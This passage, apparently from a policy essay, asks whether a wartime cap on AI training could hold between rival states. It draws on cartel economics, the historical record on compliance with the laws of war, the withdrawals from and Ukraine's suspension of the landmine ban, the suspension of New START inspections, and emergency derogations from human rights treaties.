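Later models confirmed that duration matters. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) assumes that firms can foresee the demand cycle. The gain from cheating is still largest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, because a price war then costs them relatively little. *Protection and the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1995) studies trade and finds that rapid growth during a lasting upswing helps governments keep tariffs low, while a one-off jump in trade leads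 to protection.

The treaty example shows how much the expected length of a war matters for a wartime cap. The discount factor is still 0.8 and the wartime temptation still 12, but restraint is now worth more during the war and falls back to 2 a year in a lasting peace afterwards. If both powers are sure the war will end this year, each loses only 8 if the agreement collapses, however dangerous a wartime race would be, because there are no later war years in which to suffer it. This loss is smaller than the temptation, so the full limit fails. If each year of war has an even chance of being the last, so that the war lasts two years on average, the limit holds only if restraint is worth at least 8 in each year of war. That minimum falls to about 4.7 if the war lasts four years on average, and to 3 if it never ends.

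A limit that tightens during war is easier to sustain in a long war than a short one, provided the governments still care about the later years. A government that expects to win within months has little reason to fear retaliation that would come after that. Even in a long war, governments could again be tempted to cheat near the end, when a breach might still decide the outcome but the enemy would have little time left to respond.

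Bagwell and Staiger doubted that persistence would preserve restraint in their first trade model, because governments often look only a short way ahead. That reason for doubt seems stronger for a government under attack.

### If the powers cannot see each other's conduct

Firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model see the state of demand and, after each round, everyone's prices, so they detect any cheating at once and never punish anyone by mistake. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's model, firms see only the market price. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) explains that a low price in that model could mean either weak demand or a rival's secret sales. Firms have to respond with a price war in both cases, because otherwise cheating would be safe. Price wars therefore break out even when no firm has cheated.

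Two warring AI powers would face a similar problem. If the enemy's drones suddenly improved, the cause could be an illegal training run or better use of an older model. A power that never retaliated in such unclear cases would invite cheating, while one that always did would eventually end a treaty that both sides were obeying. The more false alarms the powers expect, the less the treaty is worth to them, and the less they would lose if cheating ended it.

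Separately, restraint becomes harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because the delay lets a cheat build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the treaty example, a cheat would gain from cheating for more than a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) treats the time left to respond as the main constraint on a pause in AI development.

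Exceptions that depend on private information also cause problems. Athey and colleagues model firms that each know only their own costs. If a firm could cut its price whenever it claimed that its costs were low, every firm would claim low costs. Under fairly broad conditions, patient firms do best to agree on one price regardless of their costs. Less patient firms may need an escape clause that lets a low-cost firm cut its price without retaliation. A wartime cap that depends on the outbreak of open war has an advantage because both sides can see whether war has broken out. An exemption for a secret emergency would lose that advantage.

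### Whether the victim can still retaliate

A cheated firm in these models can always retaliate by selling at cost for as long as it likes. A state at war may have fewer options. In peacetime it could answer a breach of the AI cap by stopping trade or leaving other agreements. Bagwell and Staiger note that countries can support cooperation in one area with the threat of losing it in another where they have slack. But two states already at war have probably given up much of that cooperation.

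A state can still match the breach with a training run of its own, but only if it has spare chips. Fabra's *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* found that when firms have little capacity, a cheat may lose less when rivals retaliate as demand rises, even though there is more profit to protect. A state whose data centres were already fully occupied with the war might likewise be unable to threaten a race that would hurt the cheat much.

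A harsher threat could make up for this in principle. In Bagwell and Staiger's trade model, the threat to stop all trade supports lower tariffs than the threat of a tariff war. But they suspect that countries would not carry it out, since both would rather renegotiate than lose all their trade. Two AI powers that feared losing control of their own systems would have the same reason to negotiate a return to the cap after a breach. Their shared fear makes restraint valuable, but it also makes a threat to race forever harder to believe, so a state could cheat and count on renegotiating.

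Above all, the treaty calculation assumes that both sides will still be there to deal with each other. A state that has lost the war cannot retaliate. Gan cites work by Garfinkel and Skaperdas in which rivals choose to fight because an advantage won now also benefits the winner later. A successful AI breakout, a sudden or secret advance beyond the agreed limit, might bring such an advantage. At the extreme, it could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals and keep doing so.

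Even a modest chance that a breach will end the contest breaks the treaty in the favourable case, where the temptation to cheat and the loss from retaliation were both 12. If that chance is one in four, the cheat expects to lose only 9 from later retaliation, and it also gains a one in four chance of total victory. A self-enforcing limit can therefore be strictest in war only if the forbidden systems are dangerous enough to frighten both governments but unlikely to win the war for whichever side builds them first.

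## When have warring states kept to the laws of war?

States at war sometimes have to keep a bargain with an enemy that is trying to destroy them, which cartels and trading partners rarely have to do. The laws of war are the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict, such as the bans on using poison gas and on killing prisoners. They apply once fighting has begun, when the motive to break them is strong, so states' record of keeping them is the closest large body of evidence on whether a wartime AI cap could hold.

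Rules against killing prisoners are an imperfect comparison for limits on AI, because killing prisoners rarely wins a war, whereas a government might well expect a better AI model to win one. Rules on gas, submarines and bombing are a closer comparison, because they limit weapons that commanders have thought could decide a campaign.

### How a rule can hold with nobody to enforce it

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has made the most thorough attempt to explain when these laws work. He presented draft chapters at New York University, in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), and published the book in 2014.

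Like a cartel's agreement, the laws of war have to be self-enforcing, but more than one pattern of behaviour can be. Two armies might both spare prisoners, or both kill them, because each expects the other to do the same. A public treaty makes clear which pattern to expect, and a state that ratifies (formally accepts) the treaty signals that it intends to comply. States enforce the treaty through reciprocity, complying while the other side complies and answering its violations in kind.

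Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, shows how much soldiers' expectations alone can affect whether they keep to the laws of war. Soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs, and each either honours or breaks a rule, such as sparing an enemy who surrenders. Neither loses anything if both honour it, and each loses 1 if both break it. Suppose that a soldier who honours the rule loses 1.1 when his enemy breaks it, and that a soldier who breaks it against an enemy who honours it gains 0.1, minus a personal reluctance that varies evenly across the army from 0 to 1. Only one soldier in ten would then break the rule against an enemy he trusted to honour it.

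With these invented numbers, the model has three outcomes in which no soldier would want to act differently. About 11% of soldiers break the rule in the first, about 89% in the second, and all of them in the third. The soldiers and their payoffs are the same in all three, and only their expectations of the enemy differ. But expectations can support restraint only when trusting the enemy is not too dangerous. If the loss to a soldier who honours the rule alone rises from 1.1 to 1.5, the first two outcomes disappear and everyone breaks the rule.

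Governments face a different calculation. Morrow treats a war as a series of battles, in which violating a rule raises a government's chance of winning the next battle but also does the government some harm. If a violation raises that chance by ten percentage points and does harm equal to 2% of the value of what the war is about, the government gains by violating whenever the difference between winning and losing the battle is worth more than 20% of that value. That difference is greatest for a side on the verge of winning the war, which also has little to fear from retaliation. Morrow therefore expected governments to commit their first violations either at the start of a war, since a government that gains by violating has no reason to wait, or late in the war, when they are winning.

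### What happened in the wars of the twentieth century

Morrow tested these ideas on the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in China in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case in his data is one side's treatment of one enemy under one kind of rule, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. He covers nine kinds of rule: aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, the wounded, and declarations of war. He leaves declarations of war out of most of the analysis because a state attacked without one cannot retaliate in kind.

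Morrow and his assistants sorted the cases into four levels of compliance, based on how serious and how frequent each side's violations were. In the 947 cases for which they had evidence, the side complied fully in 41% and committed only minor or infrequent violations in 32%. Compliance was low in 21%, and in 6% the violations were so serious and common that the rule might as well not have existed.

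The two sides usually behaved alike. They were at the same level of compliance in 54% of cases and more than one level apart in only 7%. Reciprocity could produce this pattern, but so could two governments that each meant to behave well, or a savage war that made both behave badly. The data cannot directly show which explanation is right because they score each side's conduct over a whole war. They also have gaps, since people who commit atrocities tend to hide them. Where specialist histories did not report the use of gas, for example, Morrow assumed that nobody had used it.

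In the simple counts, full compliance was only slightly more common when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty (42% of cases) than when they had not (39%). The effect is clearer after Morrow adjusts for the kind of rule, the type of government, the intensity of the war and other influences. Joint ratification then makes full compliance somewhat more likely, and it makes a side's response to enemy violations between 28% and 162% stronger, depending on the type of government and on the comparison. Both results fit the theory, but they depend on whether Morrow has adjusted for the right things.

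In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) finds that democracies complied more with treaties they had ratified, while ratification by other governments changed little unless their enemy had ratified too. The paper treats a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. But when neither side had ratified, democracies had the worst predicted record of any group, partly because they did much of the bombing of cities and no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. Democracies therefore don't seem to have complied out of a general sense of decency.

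Compliance was worst, on average, in wars where only one side had ratified the relevant treaty. On a scale from 2 (both sides complied fully) to 8 (neither complied at all), these wars averaged 4.2, compared with about 3.8 when both sides had ratified and 3.7 when neither had. These averages do not adjust for the kind of rule, but they offer no support for the hope that one state's restraint will lead its enemy to show restraint too.

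Violations tended to come early. Morrow estimates that a side had about a 15% chance of committing its first violation of a rule within a month of the war's start, and a little over 40% within a year if the war lasted that long. The daily risk was highest in the opening days and fell by more than half within a month. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five in six chance of breaking it within five days. That speed is hard to explain as coincidence, though Morrow cannot show that each of those second violations was meant as retaliation.

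The kind of rule mattered more than anything else he measured, as these averages on the same scale suggest.

| Rules on | Average score for both sides | Who can usually break them |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2.5 | High command |
| Armistices | 3.3 | Local commanders |
| Aerial bombing | 3.4 | Pilots and their commanders |
| Conduct at sea | 3.6 | Ship captains |
| Cultural property | 4.2 | Individual soldiers |
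| The wounded | 4.2 | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | 4.6 | Individual soldiers |
| Civilians | 5.1 | Individual soldiers |

Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian. When many people can break a rule on their own, the enemy struggles to tell individual crimes from government policy. Morrow calls this "noise", and it can start a cycle of retaliation that neither government wanted. The poor record on protecting civilians probably has more than one cause, since civilians are also less able than soldiers to hit back.

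### Restraint and escalation in the Second World War

Germany treated Western prisoners far better than Soviet ones in the Second World War. About 100,000 captured soldiers from the Western powers (4%) died in German camps, while more than three million Soviet prisoners (57%) died. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, presents this contrast as the clearest illustration of the book's argument. Germany and the Western powers had both ratified the treaties on prisoners, and the Western powers indicated that they would treat German captives humanely. The Soviet Union had not ratified the treaties or shown that it would follow them.

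Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners is weak evidence for reciprocity. Morrow dates the first German violation against them to 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded, so it can hardly have been a response to how the Soviet army treated Germans. He concludes that German leaders had decided humane treatment did not serve their interests. Nazi racial ideology could have produced the same cruelty whatever treaties the Soviet Union had signed. Reciprocity better explains how Germany and the Western Allies treated each other's prisoners, since each side held men the other wanted back alive.

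In the Pacific, restraint broke down among the soldiers themselves. Japan had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners. In 1942 it announced that it would apply the convention with any necessary changes, but it fell far short of doing so. Some Japanese soldiers raised white flags to lure Americans into the open and shoot them. American soldiers began to ignore white flags and stopped taking prisoners. This resembles the bad outcome in Morrow's model, in which even soldiers who prefer restraint break the rule to protect themselves.

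Limits on **gas** held better, but only after failing badly in the First World War. At Ypres in April 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders and argued that it had kept its promise, because the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles that spread gas. Britain and France responded by releasing gas from cylinders too, and France fired the first gas shells in February 1916. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, probably because they feared retaliation. Japan used gas extensively against China, which had no chemical weapons to retaliate with.

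But fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, point out that the United States did not use gas against Japan even though it faced no threat of retaliation in kind. They also cite Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as wars in which states held back without that threat. They argue that norms, or shared beliefs about which weapons are acceptable, help explain this restraint. Japan's gas attacks show that a norm may not protect a weak enemy, but the American decision suggests that states sometimes spare one.

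Limits on submarines broke down much sooner. Treaties restricted attacks on unarmed merchant ships, but Morrow dates Germany's first violation against the Western Allies to 3 September 1939, the day Britain and France declared war. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor. This risked retaliation, because American forces in the Pacific depended on merchant ships that Japanese submarines could have attacked. Japan did not respond with a similar campaign, and the United States gained a huge advantage.

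City bombing escalated too, with no treaty in force to restrain it. Before the war, some advocates of air power argued that threatening civilians was the humane choice because it would deter wars or end them quickly. During the war, Germany, Britain and the United States bombed cities on a large scale. One American raid in June 1945 destroyed 22% of the buildings in Fukuoka, Japan.

Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II* outlines a 1994 article in which Jeffrey Legro offered a rival explanation for this uneven record. He attributed much of the escalation that neither side wants to military culture, meaning an armed service's settled view of the kind of war it should fight. A bomb that hits the wrong target need not lead to a campaign against cities, but a service that already believes in such a campaign will use the accident, and its propaganda value, as a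 reason to begin one.

Legro's account explains Japan's use of submarines better than reciprocity does. Japan had the means to retaliate and a strong reason to. If its naval officers thought of submarines mainly as weapons against warships, their failure to attack merchant shipping makes sense. His account could also help explain why armies with little enthusiasm for gas left it unused. Its weakness is that historians can too easily infer a service's beliefs from its later actions.

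The two explanations can also work together, when an unclear violation prompts a response and military culture shapes it. If so, a government trying to keep a wartime limit would have to worry about its own armed forces as well as the enemy's, because a general who thinks the forbidden weapon will win the war has little reason to react calmly to a doubtful report of cheating.

### Did the treaties do the work?

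Another large study casts some doubt on Morrow's findings. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) examined the intentional killing of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than other states. This was also true for democracies that had joined the treaties, and for wars in which both sides had joined.

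Valentino, Huth and Croco found that strategy explained the killing of civilians better. States killed significantly more civilians when they fought wars of attrition, guerrilla resistance, long wars, or wars with expansive aims. They argue that governments kill enemy civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or damage war production. The same hope of ending the war on good terms would tempt a government to break a wartime AI cap.

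The studies conflict only in part. Morrow's estimates combine eight kinds of rule, and civilians come last in his ranking, so better treatment of prisoners or the wounded could account for much of the benefit he finds. He also scores overall conduct, not just intentional killing. But some disagreement remains, because Morrow finds that joint ratification helped most with the rules that individual soldiers can break, including those that protect civilians.

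A deeper problem is that states may ratify treaties they already meant to follow. A government loses little by promising to feed prisoners it already intends to feed, while one that intends to starve them may stay out. Treaty members would then behave better than non-members even if the treaty had changed nobody's conduct.

Morrow accepts much of this. As Chilton explains, Morrow thinks treaties matter because negotiating and ratifying them reveals what states want, not because it changes what they want. Revealing a preference can still change behaviour. In the soldier model, the same army breaks the rule 11% or 89% of the time depending on what it expects of the enemy, so a believable signal could make a large difference. But the historical data cannot cleanly separate signals that improved behaviour from signals followed by good behaviour that would have happened anyway.

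Ratification may also have become less informative. Chilton notes that 196 states have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so we can now learn little about any one state from its membership. He suggests that pressing reluctant states to join weakens the signal further. He also finds Morrow's tests hard to follow, and questions how well lessons from the World Wars will apply now that wars between states are less common.

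### Why states outlawed reprisals but still think in terms of reciprocity

A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act committed in response to an enemy's violation and meant to stop further ones. States once accepted reprisals as part of war. The Lieber Code of 1863, one of the first written codes of the laws of war, allowed them under certain conditions.

On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, a group of Japanese officers in Fukuoka took seventeen captured American airmen outside the city and beheaded them. The officers were acting under a 1942 law that treated air raids on Japan as crimes punishable by death. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who led them, later testified that the law was meant to deter raids and to frighten American mothers into starting an antiwar movement. Because Japan was already surrendering, the killings could no longer deter raids, and the airmen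 had not chosen America's bombing policy.

In the 1949 Geneva Conventions, states promised to respect the rules "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy did, and banned reprisals against prisoners and civilians protected by the conventions. Reformers feared that each side would otherwise excuse its cruelty by claiming that the other had started it.

Governments still thought about reciprocity, however, as the political scientist Bryan Peeler argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025). When new protocols in 1977 extended protections to some irregular fighters, the United States and the United Kingdom objected that those fighters might offer nothing in return. After the attacks of September 2001, both sides of an American debate over how to treat terrorists assumed that reciprocity mattered. Some officials argued that terrorists had no claim to treatment they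 would never give, while others answered that humane treatment would strengthen America's case if an enemy captured its own soldiers.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), Peeler also distinguishes specific from diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is a direct exchange between enemies, as when Russia and Ukraine swap prisoners. Diffuse reciprocity is a looser expectation that allies, the public and other governments will reward good conduct over time. Peeler thinks diffuse reciprocity can sustain restraint even against an enemy who cheats.

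That may be true of prisoners, since treating them well is a relatively small burden. Outside approval is a less reliable incentive when a breach might win the war, because it may come slowly and may not make up for a defeat. The idea is also hard to test, since almost any compliance could reflect a hope for approval. Peeler is more convincing when he argues that banning reprisals has not stopped governments from expecting something in return.

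The moral case against reprisals is strongest when they harm captives and civilians, and weaker when they only break a limit on weapons or technology. A state that answered an illegal AI training run with one of its own would not be punishing prisoners for their government's decision. A treaty could therefore allow this kind of retaliation without weakening the 1949 Geneva Conventions, though the threat of it might not deter violations.

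### The conditions reciprocity needs

A state has to know about a violation before it can respond. The Allies could not see inside Japanese prison camps, so they could not check Japan's 1942 promise directly. Iran and Iraq had both joined the 1925 treaty banning chemical weapons. Within two months of Iraq's invasion in September 1980, Iran accused Iraq of using them, but outside experts did not document their use until March 1984.

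A violation also has to be recognisable as one. Germany's argument about gas cylinders shows how a narrowly worded rule can give a government an excuse. Morrow expected states to retaliate more strongly against clear violations, but found that clarity made no difference when both sides had ratified the treaty. He had only ten cases of legally doubtful violations, which may have been too few to detect a difference.

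For the laws of war to hold, the victim of a violation needs some way to retaliate. Morrow lists sixteen cases in which one side behaved much better than its enemy. In most of them, the better-behaved side had little ability to retaliate. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing, for example, and North Korea could not answer the bombing of its cities. At most seven cases look like deliberate restraint, mostly in the treatment of wounded soldiers.

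States might answer a violation of one rule by breaking another, as the officers at Fukuoka did. Morrow looked for a regular pattern of this and found almost none. Limiting retaliation to the rule that was broken may keep a war from getting worse, but it also means that a state unable to respond in kind should not count on other threats to protect it.

Even a victim able to retaliate may not deter an enemy that gains enough by moving first, and the first blow can also leave the victim unable to retaliate. Morrow examined seventeen serious early violations that his statistics had failed to predict. In at least eleven, the violator stood to come out ahead even if its victim retaliated. When the First World War began, France interned 45,000 German and Austrian civilians, far more people than Germany and Austria-Hungary could have interned in return. In 1941, Germany destroyed much of the Soviet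 air force in the first days of its invasion, which left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate for the bombing of its cities.

Governments that want to keep a rule also need control over the people who could break it. In Morrow's model of military discipline, a government that can detect violations easily watches its soldiers closely enough to deter them all. If detection is hard, it doesn't watch them at all. Real armies presumably don't fit this pattern exactly, but the model suggests why an army might break rules that its government sincerely wants to keep. Central control also makes it easier for leaders to break a limit thoroughly if they want to. When violations were state policy, compliance was low or absent in 58% of cases, compared with 33% when individuals were responsible.

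Finally, both sides must expect enough time ahead for retaliation to matter. Half the wars in Morrow's data lasted less than about eight months, which leaves little time to punish a late breach. His theory implies that the side closest to victory should commit such breaches, but there is little evidence for this. He found nine cases in which the first serious violation came after at least a year of war. In five, neither side was winning, and in none was the violator clearly about to win.

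Only one of the nine violators was clearly losing, so these cases also give little support to the common belief that desperate losers break the rules. That violator was Serbia, which in 1915 forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march through the Albanian mountains with its retreating army. Prisoner exchanges better illustrate how an expected future can support restraint, because a side that mistreats its captives has less to trade later for its own soldiers.

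## Have treaties that forbid leaving or relaxing in wartime held?

Most arms control treaties let a state leave under the pressure of war, and a similar exit would defeat a wartime AI cap. Several treaties on the conduct of war instead require a state at war to remain a member until the war ends. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans antipersonnel landmines, is the best recent test of such a clause because Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave several members a strong reason to want the mines back.

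### What members of the landmine ban promised

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on or disturbs them, and they go on killing civilians long after a war. Members of the Mine Ban Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. Under Article 20, a member can withdraw by giving six months' notice and explaining its reasons. But if it is at war when the six months run out, the withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. The convention has no provision for suspending it.

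A country that fears invasion can gain from breaking this promise, because mines cost little and slow attacking troops. Other members can object and ask for an explanation, but they can't impose a penalty under the convention. Russia never joined, so a member that keeps the promise while fighting Russia gets no restraint in return.

### Five countries left before war reached them

Five countries near Russia gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the convention. The dates below are from the United Nations' *Chapter XXVI*, the official list of the convention's members.

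| Country | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five states said they were leaving the convention because of the danger from Russia. Estonia's notice said it wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Latvia argued that no alternative could replace what mines add to its defences (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Lithuania argued that membership protected nobody, since Russia had mined Ukraine extensively even though Ukraine was a member (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Finland cited its defence needs after Russia's war changed the security of Europe (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland’s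 withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). Poland said its "legal and moral restraint" created an imbalance that an enemy could exploit (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025).

None of the five was at war, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* that his country faced no immediate military threat. If any of them had waited for an attack, Article 20 would have kept it in the convention until the war ended.

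A clause that keeps states in a treaty during war can make leaving early sensible even when war is unlikely. Suppose leaving would do a government 1 unit of harm by damaging its reputation, and fighting a war without mines would do it 20 units. If it could leave the moment war broke out, it should wait, since it might never need to leave. If it couldn't leave once war began, it should leave now if it thinks the chance of war is above 5%.

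It is less clear that Article 20 caused the five withdrawals, since none of the governments gave it as a reason. They might have left early anyway, because they needed time to rearm. Finland had destroyed over one million mines by 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland*, and Latvia had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2010. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) offers another explanation, that the governments mainly wanted to show they would do anything to defend themselves. Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the Ottawa Convention, so fear of Russia alone does not explain the withdrawals.

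A state that had dismantled its largest AI data centres under a treaty would be in a similar position to Finland. It could not rebuild them in the first week of a war, so if it expected to need them, it would have to leave the treaty well before the war began.

### Ukraine claimed a right the text does not give

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave the Ottawa Convention as its neighbours did. Its president nevertheless signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), this made Ukraine the first member to refuse the convention's obligations during an ongoing war. Within days, a member of parliament acknowledged in Media Center Ukraine's *Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention involves key procedural hurdles for Ukraine* (2025) that a withdrawal would be on hold until the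 fighting stopped.

Parliament then tried suspension instead, with 299 votes in favour of suspending the convention until Russia's aggression has completely stopped, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention*. Ukraine's one-sentence notice to other countries, printed in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), suspends the convention as of 17 July 2025. It cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, but doesn't name an article.

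Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that Ukraine's own law cites Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had given Russia an advantage that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined the mine ban treaty, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

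Lawyers disagree about how weak this argument is. Human Rights Watch rejects it outright in *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), arguing that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, is less certain in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He thinks the war could arguably count as a fundamental change, because the convention is partly a disarmament treaty and Ukraine may have joined assuming it would never face such an imbalance.

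But Kolb adds that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force. Even with a good case, Ukraine would first have had to consult the other members. Kolb also considers whether a state with the right to withdraw can take the milder step of suspending. If it can, the suspension would have to meet the same conditions as a withdrawal, so it would start only after the war.

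The treaty's clause about members at war also weakens Ukraine's claim of surprise, because it shows the drafters foresaw that members might have to fight. Ukraine needs the narrower claim that they did not foresee a long war against a non-member that used mines freely, which may be true.

Switzerland's government decided in October 2025 to object to Ukraine's suspension, according to Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine’s suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, and a handful of other states also objected. The convention's members met in Geneva that December, but Ukraine did not attend. After negotiations that Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* calls challenging, the members affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension. They also called on Ukraine to "further engage" with the convention, Abramson reports.

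Ukraine therefore remains legally bound, but it appears to be using mines. UN News (2025) reported signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones seem to have dropped, though the extent was unclear. A year later, ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that the campaigners who monitor the ban had found that Ukraine was using mines. Some of this use may predate the suspension. In late 2024 the United States had announced that it would send Ukraine mines, which a member may not lawfully acquire.

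The convention still has 162 members, but most of them do not expect to be invaded, so their continued membership is weak evidence that wartime promises hold. Among the states that felt most threatened, five left while they could and one, Ukraine, announced an exception for itself. The main evidence in the convention's favour is that Ukraine waited until the fourth year of the full-scale war to do so.

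Russia never joined the convention, which limits how much this evidence can show about AI. Poland told the other members in 2025 that disarmament "cannot be one-sided". An AI cap between two rivals would bind both, so each could hope that its own restraint would keep the other's in place. Ukraine could not hope for that from Russia. But mines rarely decide a war, and a government that thought a new AI model might win it a war would have a stronger motive than Ukraine's to find a way around the treaty's terms.

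### Rights that no emergency can suspend

Human rights treaties also set rules for emergencies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in force since 1976, lets a government suspend some rights (called derogation), such as freedom of movement, when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. The government must tell the other members which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain rights, including the right not to be tortured or enslaved.

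*Emergency and Escape* (2011), by Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss, used worldwide data on emergencies and derogations from 1976 to 2007 and found that stable democracies, and countries whose courts can check the executive, were the most likely to use the formal procedure to derogate. They argue that these governments want legal cover because voters and judges could otherwise punish them for restricting rights. A government that fears neither has less reason to file a notice.

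In *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?* (2013), Eric Neumayer compared human rights violations across countries and years, with and without a notified emergency, and separated the rights that governments may suspend from those they may not. Autocracies committed more violations during these emergencies, including violations of rights they were not allowed to suspend. He did not find the same general increase in democracies.

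These results suggest that calling a right absolute does little to protect it where nobody inside the country can enforce it. They do not prove that the treaty restrained the democracies, which might have behaved much the same without it. Governments also declare emergencies in response to crises, so it is hard to separate the effect of the declaration from that of the crisis.

Democracies have broken the ban on torture too. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States narrowed its definition of torture rather than claim that the emergency gave it a right to torture. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA waterboarded three prisoners, and the department withdrew the advice in 2004. The lawyers' narrow definition resembled Germany's argument about gas cylinders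 in 1915. A government under an AI cap might likewise split one large training run into several smaller ones and declare each one legal.

A court can enforce the ban on torture, but slowly. In 1971, British forces in Northern Ireland questioned fourteen men using hooding, loud noise, hours of standing against a wall, and deprivation of sleep, food and drink. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1978 that this was inhuman and degrading treatment, which is forbidden even in an emergency. The British government had already given up the techniques in 1972, after protests at home. A ruling that came seven years after an illegal AI training run would be of little use to the other side.

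The ban on torture also differs from an AI cap in what a government gains by cheating. A government may torture to get information or frighten its opponents, but it does not usually fall behind a rival by refraining. This makes the ban on torture easier to keep than an AI cap, yet governments have often broken it.

### Russia kept the limits and refused the inspectors

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It came into force in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To verify compliance, each side could inspect sites on the other's territory up to eighteen times a year, and the two exchanged data and regular notifications. Either could withdraw on much the same terms as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty had no special rule for war and no clause allowing suspension.

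Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in America. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He argued that it was absurd for Americans to expect access to Russian nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck the Engels bomber base two months earlier.

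Russia gained secrecy from the suspension, and perhaps some leverage over American support for Ukraine. It said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but could enforce the treaty only by responding in kind, so in 2023 it stopped sending Russia most of its own data and notifications. American officials later reported that Russia might at times have gone slightly over the warhead limit, though they saw no large build-up above it. The treaty expired in February 2026.

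Inspections between Russia and the United States did not last through the war in Ukraine, even though the two countries were not fighting each other directly. This supports the suspicion that Chinese inspectors would not keep approving training runs in American data centres during a war between China and the United States. Inspectors who can confirm that a site complies with a treaty can also learn where it is and how to damage it.

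The limits lasted longer than the inspections. Part of the reason may be that neither side had much to gain from a few hundred extra warheads when it already had well over a thousand. Each side could also still see the other's missile silos and bombers by satellite. Both advantages would be weaker for an AI cap, because a tenfold larger training run might matter a great deal and satellite images cannot show what the chips inside a building are doing.

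### Turkey closed the straits to both sides

The Montreux Convention of 1936 is one of the few treaties with a rule that tightens in war, and Turkey applied that rule in 2022. The convention governs the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles, the Turkish straits that connect the Black Sea with the Mediterranean. In peacetime, warships may pass under certain restrictions. When other countries are at war and Turkey is neutral, Turkey must close the straits to those countries' warships, except for ships returning to their home bases.

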